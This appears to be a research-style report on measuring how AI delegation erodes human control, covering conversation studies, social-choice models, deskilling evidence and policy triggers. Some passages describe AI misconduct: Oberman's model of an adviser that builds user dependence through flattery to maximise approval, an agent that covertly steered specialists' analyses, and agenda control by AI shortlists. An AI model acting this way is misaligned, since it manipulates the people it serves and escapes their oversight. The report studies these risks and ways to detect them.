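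In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team approving 1,000 targets one after another in that time would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had 29 minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war. The pace is a good reason to ask how carefully people reviewed the strikes, but answering that requires knowing how many reviewers there were, how long they spent and what share of targets they rejected.

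One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the intelligence was out of date, more time might not have helped a reviewer who could only check the target against the same records.

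Early reports about fast review can also be wrong. News stories about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select targets in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human decision when they set that level, before operators reviewed any individual target.

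Experimental evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the effect seems to depend on the task. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete Kahn and colleagues' survey in peacetime, so their good results may not carry over to a headquarters that has to approve hundreds of strikes a day.

### Advice that no delegation count includes

Human review at least leaves a record that an AI system recommended something, but much personal advice leaves no record outside the conversation. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, then copies and sends the message it suggests, any official count would treat the decision as their own.

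*Who's in Charge?* tried to measure how often such conversations reduce people's control over their own lives. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want.

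Researchers can't see a person's values in a chat record, so the study mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

- **Distorted beliefs**, for example when the AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is following them.
- **Distorted value judgements**, when the user lets the AI decide who is a good person or what is right.
- **Distorted actions**, when the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to say to a partner.

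Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 in the Claude app for three kinds of disempowerment potential. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software.

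Actual harm was harder to detect. The study found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent AI-written messages, then came back to say they regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to say so.

The ratings are rough. Claude's labels were within one level of human labels over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A "mild" case that Claude labeled "moderate" would count as agreement and still be included in the 8%.

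The researchers also analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the trend. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users. Users may also send less feedback about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated conversations.

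Users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average only where there were signs, often statements of regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgement. User approval is therefore a poor test of whether advice leaves people in control. AI companies also use human preferences to train their models, which could encourage disempowering replies. But when the researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

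### How reliance on advice could grow

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk. The person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message can change ε for the next round:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message encourages reliance, for instance through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but no longer overrules the assistant.

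The adviser earns approval for each message. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns 0.1 less than the best answer. But people who rely on the adviser rate everything it says more highly. In Oberman's numerical example, the first such message permanently raises reliance by 0.01, so each later round earns 0.01 more approval. Approval in each round counts 95% as much as approval in the round before.

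In a session of 15 rounds, the first reliance-building message adds about 0.097 to later approval, which is less than the approval it loses. In a session of 16 rounds it adds about 0.102, which is more than it loses. An adviser that maximises approval would therefore give only straight answers in the shorter session and start building reliance in the longer one, although its goals are the same in both. If the relationship had no end, the formula implies that the adviser would keep building reliance until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. For a more patient adviser, which values each round at 99% of the one before, the figure is about 90%.

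A safety check before launch can't detect this, because ε is low at that point and no single message does much harm. Oberman finds that an enforced cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Even with memory wiping, a trusting user could still follow bad advice within one session. Neither safeguard can undo the effects of advice the person has already followed.

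The model shows that an adviser could gain power without being able to act, but its numbers are invented, so they can't be used to predict when a real chatbot would gain power. The person in the model either obeys advice or ignores it, which leaves out one of the main benefits of advice, that people can learn from it and form a better plan of their own. The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out the possibility that people lose the ability to manage alone, which wiping the adviser's memory wouldn't restore.

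The 2026 study of Claude conversations supports one of the model's assumptions, that people tend to approve of advice that encourages dependence. Its test of the preference model is evidence that training doesn't necessarily reward such advice. Neither measures ε over time. An employer could measure it by asking a random sample of staff to write down their own answer before consulting an AI system, then recording how often they switch to the system's answer. If staff switched more often each year while the system's accuracy stayed the same, their reliance would be growing, even if every official record still named a person as the decision-maker.

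## Who can still decide, and whether control can be taken back

Groups such as parliaments, company boards and courts make many of the decisions that matter most for gradual disempowerment. Control of such a group depends on which members can win a vote together, so AI's share of the seats is a poor guide to who has control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring control directly with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions.

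A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree. It is minimal if the loss of any one member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a company board has five seats and decides by majority. It takes three members to win a vote, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

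| AI seats | AI's share of seats | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three people can still pass anything they agree on, and the AI systems need at least one person's vote. With three AI seats, the AI systems can pass anything they agree on, and the two people need at least one AI vote. Each added AI seat raises AI's share by 20 percentage points, but only the move from 40% to 60% changes who can decide alone. People lose options earlier, since the first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions of three.

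The crossover depends on the voting rule. If a five-seat board needs four votes to act, people can no longer act alone once AI has two seats, but AI can't act alone until it has four. When AI has two or three seats, neither side can act without votes from the other.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, a board that relies heavily on software might shrink from five people to three. A majority would then be two people instead of three, even though no AI system has a vote. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

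Agenda control is the most likely of these on company boards for now. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but it doesn't stop them from letting an AI system prepare every proposal they vote on.

The model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on social choice, states that when only one minimal coalition exists, a group can win if and only if it contains that coalition. Nobody outside the coalition can change the result by voting.

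This condition isn't enough to identify disempowerment, because it covers only the number of minimal coalitions and not who belongs to them. A board of five people that must decide unanimously also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. A board of five AI systems that decides by majority has ten, even though people have no say in its decisions.

### Five human votes and an AI shortlist

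Suppose five councillors have to decide what to build on an empty site. Two of them prefer housing, then a school, then a park. Two prefer a school, then a park, then housing. The fifth prefers a park, then housing, then a school. An AI system reviews the three proposals and puts two of them to a vote.

| Options on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|
| Housing and school | Housing wins 3–2 |
| School and park | School wins 4–1 |
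| Park and housing | Park wins 3–2 |

The AI system can produce any of the three results by leaving out one proposal. It doesn't vote, so the committee's delegation rate is zero, and all ten minimal coalitions still contain only people.

Even if the councillors saw all three proposals, the AI system could still choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. If they vote on two and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, because their preferences form a circle. If one proposal would beat each of the others, the order would make no difference, and the AI system could only change the result by leaving that proposal out.

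In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options AI has excluded. One way to reveal it would be to have someone else draw up a separate shortlist for a random sample of decisions and record how often the group then chooses differently.

Another approach is to measure how many outcomes people can still bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a measure of power for this. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log2(k) bits of power. If a committee is treated as one person, it has 4 bits when it can choose among 16 proposals. If an AI system cuts the list to two, the committee has 1 bit, no matter how its members vote.

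The measure treats all goals alike, so removing 14 hopeless proposals reduces the committee's power by as much as removing the 14 best. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because if the councillors would only have had time to read four of the 16 proposals, they had 2 bits to begin with. Heitzig and Potham's full measure can account for such limits, but someone has to estimate them.

An AI system can also steer people who see every option. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a dataset and an AI agent, and asked them to recommend whether to continue a policy. The specialists didn't know that, for each of four analytical choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured.

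They followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the result mostly through the earlier technical choices.

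More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so the specialists had little to lose by following the agent, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion more. The trial is still good evidence that asking experts whether they made a decision themselves won't reliably reveal AI's influence on it.

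### Voting blocs, owners and unclear membership

The board table is calculated as if members vote independently, but AI members might not, especially if they run on the same model. Suppose two AI members always vote alike, and the three people vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only if all three people oppose it, which happens one time in eight, so it is on the winning side in 87.5% of votes. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time.

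If three AI members always vote alike, they win every vote, and the ten minimal coalitions shrink in practice to one, which is the model's end state. But if the three come from different suppliers and often disagree, two people who vote together can decide a split vote by siding with the AI member in the minority. A regulator would therefore need voting records as well as a list of seats.

AI members may also follow their owner. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters. If the two AI members of a five-seat board obey its human chair, the chair controls three votes, enough to decide everything. The table would still show one all-human coalition and no all-AI coalition, so the board would look safe. AI members that take instructions from the same person should be counted as that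 person's votes.

Outside boards and parliaments, it is often unclear who the members are. Dozens of officials and AI systems might influence a ministry's decision without anyone voting. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proposes an index that weights each AI system's autonomy by how many others it influences:

Λ = sum(A_i × η_i) / k

Here k is the number of AI systems, A_i is the autonomy of system i, and η_i is the number of people and systems its output reaches, divided by the number reached by the best-connected AI system. For example, one system in the ministry writes summaries for ten officials and has an autonomy of 0.3. Another orders stationery without supervision, has an autonomy of 0.9 and reaches one person. Their average autonomy is 0.6, but the index is (0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 2, or 0.195, and most of it comes from the system that writes summaries.

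The index ranks the two systems sensibly, but it is unsuitable for tracking change. If both systems reached twice as many people, the index would stay at 0.195, because it compares each system only with the best-connected one. It also counts a connection to a minister the same as one to a trainee.

Membership is much clearer in DAOs, online organisations whose members typically vote with digital tokens and record the results on a blockchain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes capping AI agents' share of the voting power in these organisations, and notes that no DAO currently enforces one. The paper also cites research that found average participation of only 6.3%.

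Low turnout could make a cap on AI agents' token holdings ineffective. If AI agents held 5% of the tokens and always voted, while the other owners voted with 6.3% of theirs, the agents would cast about 46% of the votes. To be effective, a cap would have to apply to votes cast, and the organisation would need a way to tell which accounts belong to AI agents.

### When the loss becomes permanent

People could regain control next month of a board that AI controls today if shareholders can dismiss the AI members. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore separates how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it. Under its definition of permanent disempowerment, anyone who calls a loss of influence permanent has to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would stay blocked.

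Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from the end state. AI systems would have to agree to give up power, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

Whether a decision needs the AI members' agreement depends on who appoints them. Three AI members could keep their seats indefinitely if the five-seat board fills its own vacancies by majority vote, but if shareholders elect the board, they could replace all three at the next annual meeting. A count of coalitions should therefore include the people who can change the board's membership and voting rules, as well as those who vote on ordinary business.

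### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on skills. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen as they look. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, this help raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

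*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often endoscopists found adenomas without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months beforehand, 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

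The study compared two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the periods and the study didn't report how long endoscopists spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The endoscopists also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within months. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts.

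A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
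|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An average over that phase could also hide a brief dip, though recovery within weeks would suggest the loss is reversible.

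Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later work. Together, the studies suggest that suddenly losing access to AI can make people less careful, but they don't establish a lasting loss of skill. The doctors in all of these studies also kept doing the whole examination themselves, whereas people who fully delegate a job get no practice at it.

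Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

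That pattern is worrying because the work delegated to AI is mostly thinking. But the study was small, and it couldn't show how quickly the skills had faded because it didn't follow pilots over time. The pilots had also all learned to fly manually first, whereas a caseworker hired after an AI system took over might never have decided a claim unaided.

Randomized experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people, some of whom had AI help with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes, those who lost the help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so the effect is probably on motivation, and it might fade just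 as fast. Even a brief effect would matter in an emergency, when staff have to take over difficult work without warning.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how such effects could build up over time. It assumes that people need practice to learn, forget what they don't use, and learn more easily if they already have some ability. Under these assumptions, people who delegate more become less able, and the less able they are, the harder it is to relearn. In the model, dependence becomes irreversible beyond a critical threshold. Because that threshold follows from the assumptions, the model is better for explaining how a point of no return could arise than for locating one.

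The people who could teach a skill might disappear as well. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models good decisions as requiring both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case. In the model, people add to the shared knowledge as a by-product of learning for themselves. If an AI agent gives them good answers, they have less reason to learn, and the shared knowledge shrinks.

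*AI and Collective Knowledge* (Stone Center, 2026) summarizes a theoretical model in which moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI agents can make them worse off. The model can also have a tipping point, because shared knowledge needs constant human effort to sustain it. This suggests that the problem might not show up in an employer's figures on its own staff, since each firm could assume it can hire experts when needed while every other firm assumes the same.

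### How long it would take to go back

Reversibility is an organisation's practical ability to take a function back in a known time and at a bearable cost. The organisation can measure this ability before it needs to use it. Suppose a benefits office receives 12,000 claims a month. It used to employ 75 caseworkers who could each decide 200 claims a month, which left some spare capacity. Now AI decides 9,000 of the claims, a delegation rate of 75%, and 15 caseworkers decide the other 3,000.

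If the office has to switch off the AI system, 9,000 claims a month will pile up until it finds more caseworkers. The time this takes depends on where the other 60 went:

| | Former staff work elsewhere in the agency | Former staff have left |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | 75% | 75% |
| Time until 60 caseworkers are ready | 1 month | 6 months, to hire and train new people |
| Backlog by then | 9,000 claims | 54,000 claims |
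| Time to clear the backlog at 3,000 a month | 3 months | 18 months |
| Total time to restore normal service | 4 months | 24 months |

The second estimate is optimistic, because the 15 remaining caseworkers would decide fewer claims while they trained the newcomers. A minister facing two years of late payments might well leave a faulty system running, even with full legal power to stop it.

Four figures would give a reasonable picture of how reversible a function is:

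- **Tested manual fallback:** how many cases staff can handle correctly when the AI is off, and when the organisation last checked.
- **Time to restore:** how long it would take to return to normal service, including clearing the backlog.
- **Trained staff:** how many people can do the work unaided, how recently they did so, and how many are close to retirement.
- **Power to withdraw:** who can legally stop the system, how much notice the contract requires, and whether the organisation keeps its own records if the supplier leaves.

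The tests matter most, because managers can easily overestimate the other figures. A contingency plan might list 60 former caseworkers who haven't seen a claim in five years and don't know the current rules. Airline pilots already have to pass regular simulator tests, which include emergencies they may never face in flight. An office could run a test on a busy day without warning, then have independent caseworkers recheck a sample of the decisions.

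Such tests can cause harm. If AI helps endoscopists find adenomas in about 8 more patients out of every 100, a hospital that switches it off for 100 examinations to keep its doctors in practice may miss adenomas in about 8 people. Using recorded examinations or a simulator would avoid this, but might not reproduce the pressure of real work. For a safety-critical system, keeping a smaller group of specialists in practice could be better than testing everyone.

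Moon and Boudreaux likewise advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and places for deliberation needed to do so. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. Auditing a model can't alone show whether an organisation could stop using it, since withdrawing the same model might take weeks in one office and years in another.

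### Whether institutions still need people

People who can still do a job may have no leverage if nobody needs them to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, so this dependence is also worth measuring. Labour's share of national income is a rough measure of how much the economy depends on people's work, and labour's share of tax revenue is a rough measure of how much the government depends on it.

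These shares can fall without anyone becoming poorer. In a simplified economy, wages are £60 billion and profits £40 billion. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it raises £18 billion from wages and £8 billion from profits. AI then increases profits to £90 billion, while wages stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | £100 billion | £150 billion |
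| Labour's share of income | 60% | 40% |
| Tax revenue | £26 billion | £36 billion |
| Labour's share of tax revenue | 69% | 50% |

Workers earn as much as before, and the government has £10 billion more to spend on them. But half of the government's revenue now comes from profits, up from 31%, so the owners of AI companies have a stronger position in disputes over taxes or regulation. This relative disempowerment would not show up in average wages or the government's budget.

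The United States is still far from this position. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue, while corporate income tax supplied about 11%. The 84% figure overstates the government's dependence on workers because it includes tax on dividends and capital gains. A more useful statistic would separate tax on pay from tax on investments.

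Labour's share of income can also change for reasons largely unrelated to AI, such as trade, weaker unions or higher rents. It can stay high while most workers lose leverage, for instance if a few thousand AI engineers earn enormous salaries. It may also be slow to change, as wages are in the economic model Kulveit and colleagues describe. A falling labour share is therefore stronger evidence that workers have lost leverage than a stable share is evidence of safety.

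National rates of AI adoption and delegation are least informative about the army and police, because those services employ so few people. It would be more useful to estimate how long they, and places such as ports and power stations, could keep running if all their staff stayed at home.

Governments would have to decide who may see estimates of how long a workplace can run without its workers. An employer who learns that a port can run for six months without its crane operators has less reason to offer them a good deal. Trade unions may want to see the estimates early enough to negotiate guarantees while a strike could still stop the port.

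## Using delegation figures as triggers for action

A trigger is a measured value, fixed in advance, at which an agreed action follows. Parliament might decide, for example, that once AI settles 30% of a benefits office's claims without an official, the state auditor has three months to test whether the remaining staff could still run the office. The office may not automate anything else until it passes. This rule has a measure (the share of claims AI settles alone), a value (30%), an owner (the auditor), a response (the test and the pause) and enough time to carry it out. Without an owner and a response, the office could reach 30% and nothing would have to happen. Fixing the value early helps because each further handover will probably look sensible to the manager who approves it.

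Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind, although it concerns the speed of AI progress and not delegation across society. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this threshold, which is in the company's July 2026 safety policy. Anthropic meets it when the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

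The weak point is that Anthropic both wrote the threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. In early November 2026, the company stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its documents to say that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

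### How early a trigger has to be

The timing is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the delegated share divided by the share people keep. At 10% delegation the odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. At 50% they are 1, which is nine times as high. If the odds double every T months, the time between two levels is:

t = T × log2(later odds / earlier odds)

The delegation rate takes log2(9), or 3.17, doublings of the odds to rise from 10% to 50%. If the odds double every six months, that is about 19 months. Suppose a government needs 24 months to prepare new rules and train staff, and wants both in place before AI makes half of the decisions. It has to start four doublings before the rate reaches 50%, when the odds are 1/16 and the rate is about 6%. If it waits for 10%, it will finish about five months late.

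| Time for the odds to double | Time from 10% to 50% | Delegation rate at which a 24-month response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 19 months | 6% |
| 12 months | 38 months | 20% |
| 24 months | 76 months | 33% |

The 50% target is only an illustration, since nobody knows at what level people would find it hard to recover their influence.

Doubling times vary widely in practice. In Baden-Württemberg, the share of income tax returns that no official handles rose from 12.61% in 2022 to 15.93% in 2024, which implies that the odds double about every five years. At that pace, the share would reach 50% in about 12 years. Delegation has grown much faster in Anthropic's own research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on figures the company published, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development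 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This implies that the odds doubled about every five weeks or faster.

If delegation grew that fast everywhere, a government that needed 24 months to respond would have to start when AI led less than one task in a million, which no survey could detect, while one that needed three months could wait until AI led about 14% of tasks. For fast-moving sectors, shortening the response time therefore seems more useful than looking for an earlier signal. Parliament could pass the law in advance and have it take effect when the regulator confirms that a sector has reached the trigger value.

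Late statistics have the same effect as a slow response. If an agency collects figures once a year and publishes them six months later, the latest figure can be up to 18 months old. If the odds double every six months, adding this delay to the 24-month response time would lower the required trigger from about 6% to below 1%.

Small errors in the data matter too. Suppose two annual surveys measure delegation at 4% and then 6%, each with a margin of error of one percentage point. The best estimate is that the odds double about every 20 months. But the true figures could be 3% and 7%, in which case the odds double about every nine months, or 5% both times, in which case there is no growth.

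These calculations assume that the odds double at a constant rate, which produces an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and flattens near 100%. Many earlier technologies spread roughly like this, but delegation might not. A law that reserves 60% of decisions for people would stop the curve at 40%. A supplier could move a sector from 5% to 50% in a week by changing a default setting. At 3%, a curve that will stop at 40% looks almost the same as one that will reach 100%, so early data can't show which one a sector is following. A regulator should recalculate the timing whenever new figures arrive, and require operators to notify it before making any large change in what AI may decide.

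### False alarms and misses

Much automation is harmless, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. Suppose a regulator monitors 100 public functions, and people are really losing control of ten of them. A trigger that detects eight of the ten and wrongly goes off for a fifth of the other 90 will produce 26 alarms, of which 18 are false. If every alarm led to a ban, the regulator would mostly ban useful software, and ministers would soon raise the threshold or ignore it.

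Using two trigger levels would reduce this problem. At the lower level, the regulator could order an inspection that takes a few weeks. It would restrict further delegation only at the higher level, or if the inspectors found that staff could no longer do the work.

Misses are harder to deal with because there is no alarm to investigate. The delegation rate can be zero in a council whose members vote on an AI system's shortlist, or in an office where people nominally approve everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Guidelines call for users to audit outputs and check for mistakes, but AI agents come with almost none of the tools needed to do so. The researchers also argue that prolonged use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, a trigger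 that works in its first year could miss more each year afterwards, even if the procedure stays the same.

Firms may also relabel decisions when crossing a threshold would cost them money. Suppose an insurer receives a million claims a year, its AI system settles 600,000 of them without human involvement, and stricter rules apply once that share reaches 50%. The insurer could pay a clerk to click "approve" on 110,000 of those claims, at ten seconds each. This would take about 306 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, and lower the reported rate to 49%. Similarly, many French labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and unusually many firms there have just under 50.

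The regulator can make relabelling less attractive by weighting each approver's approvals by how often they investigate claims. If the clerk investigates none of the 110,000 claims, AI still has full authority over them and the delegation rate stays at 60%. The regulator would have to check how often approvers investigate, using timing records and unannounced audits. Fining firms for false reports, but only inspecting them for high delegation rates, would also help.

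### When AI research is automated inside a few companies

Public adoption figures could miss the most important change, which is AI companies delegating their own work to AI. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 people in total and hand all of those employees' work to AI. In a country with 160 million workers, the national delegation rate, weighted by working time, would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. But the companies might then develop much more capable models within months, and delegation in the rest of the economy could rise too quickly for any of the timetables above.

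This is the strongest limit on delegation triggers, and there is evidence that the process has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal company data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

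The main evidence METR could publish is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

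The speed-up in the researchers' own work is probably much larger than twofold. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power doesn't grow any faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find over time. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally reported.

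The acceleration in AI progress is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

Delegation figures from inside the company changed a lot, but they would not have been enough either. The faster progress began in October 2025, yet four months later Claude still led less than 1% of the research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the early acceleration, but AI can also speed up research that people still lead. As of August 2026, Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the kinds of research Anthropic measured. A trigger that counted only full automation would therefore have stayed at zero while progress doubled. In May,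 METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Capability measures have a weakness too, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models already score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so those scores could stop rising just when a trigger based on them is needed.

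Acceleration may not lead to an explosion in AI capabilities. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he did before, but considers such an explosion far from inevitable. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, although one could still slow it later. This uncertainty is a reason to have a trigger, since nobody can schedule a response in advance.

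However, someone outside the company has to be able to see the figures. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. To act on such figures, a government would need an official with a legal right to the full data and a duty to keep it secret.

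### Which risks need which trigger

Capability triggers are the better choice when one user or one AI system could cause enormous harm soon after a model gains a capability. If a model can help a small group make a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether 1% or 60% of companies use AI. The same is true of a model that could escape its developer's control.

Delegation triggers suit harms that build up through ordinary use of AI that is already good enough, such as a benefits agency's gradual loss of experienced staff. They should usually apply to one sector at a time. In the electricity model by Tapia and colleagues, efficiency can fall once enough bidders use AI, so the useful figure is the number of bidders using AI in that market, which a national average would hide.

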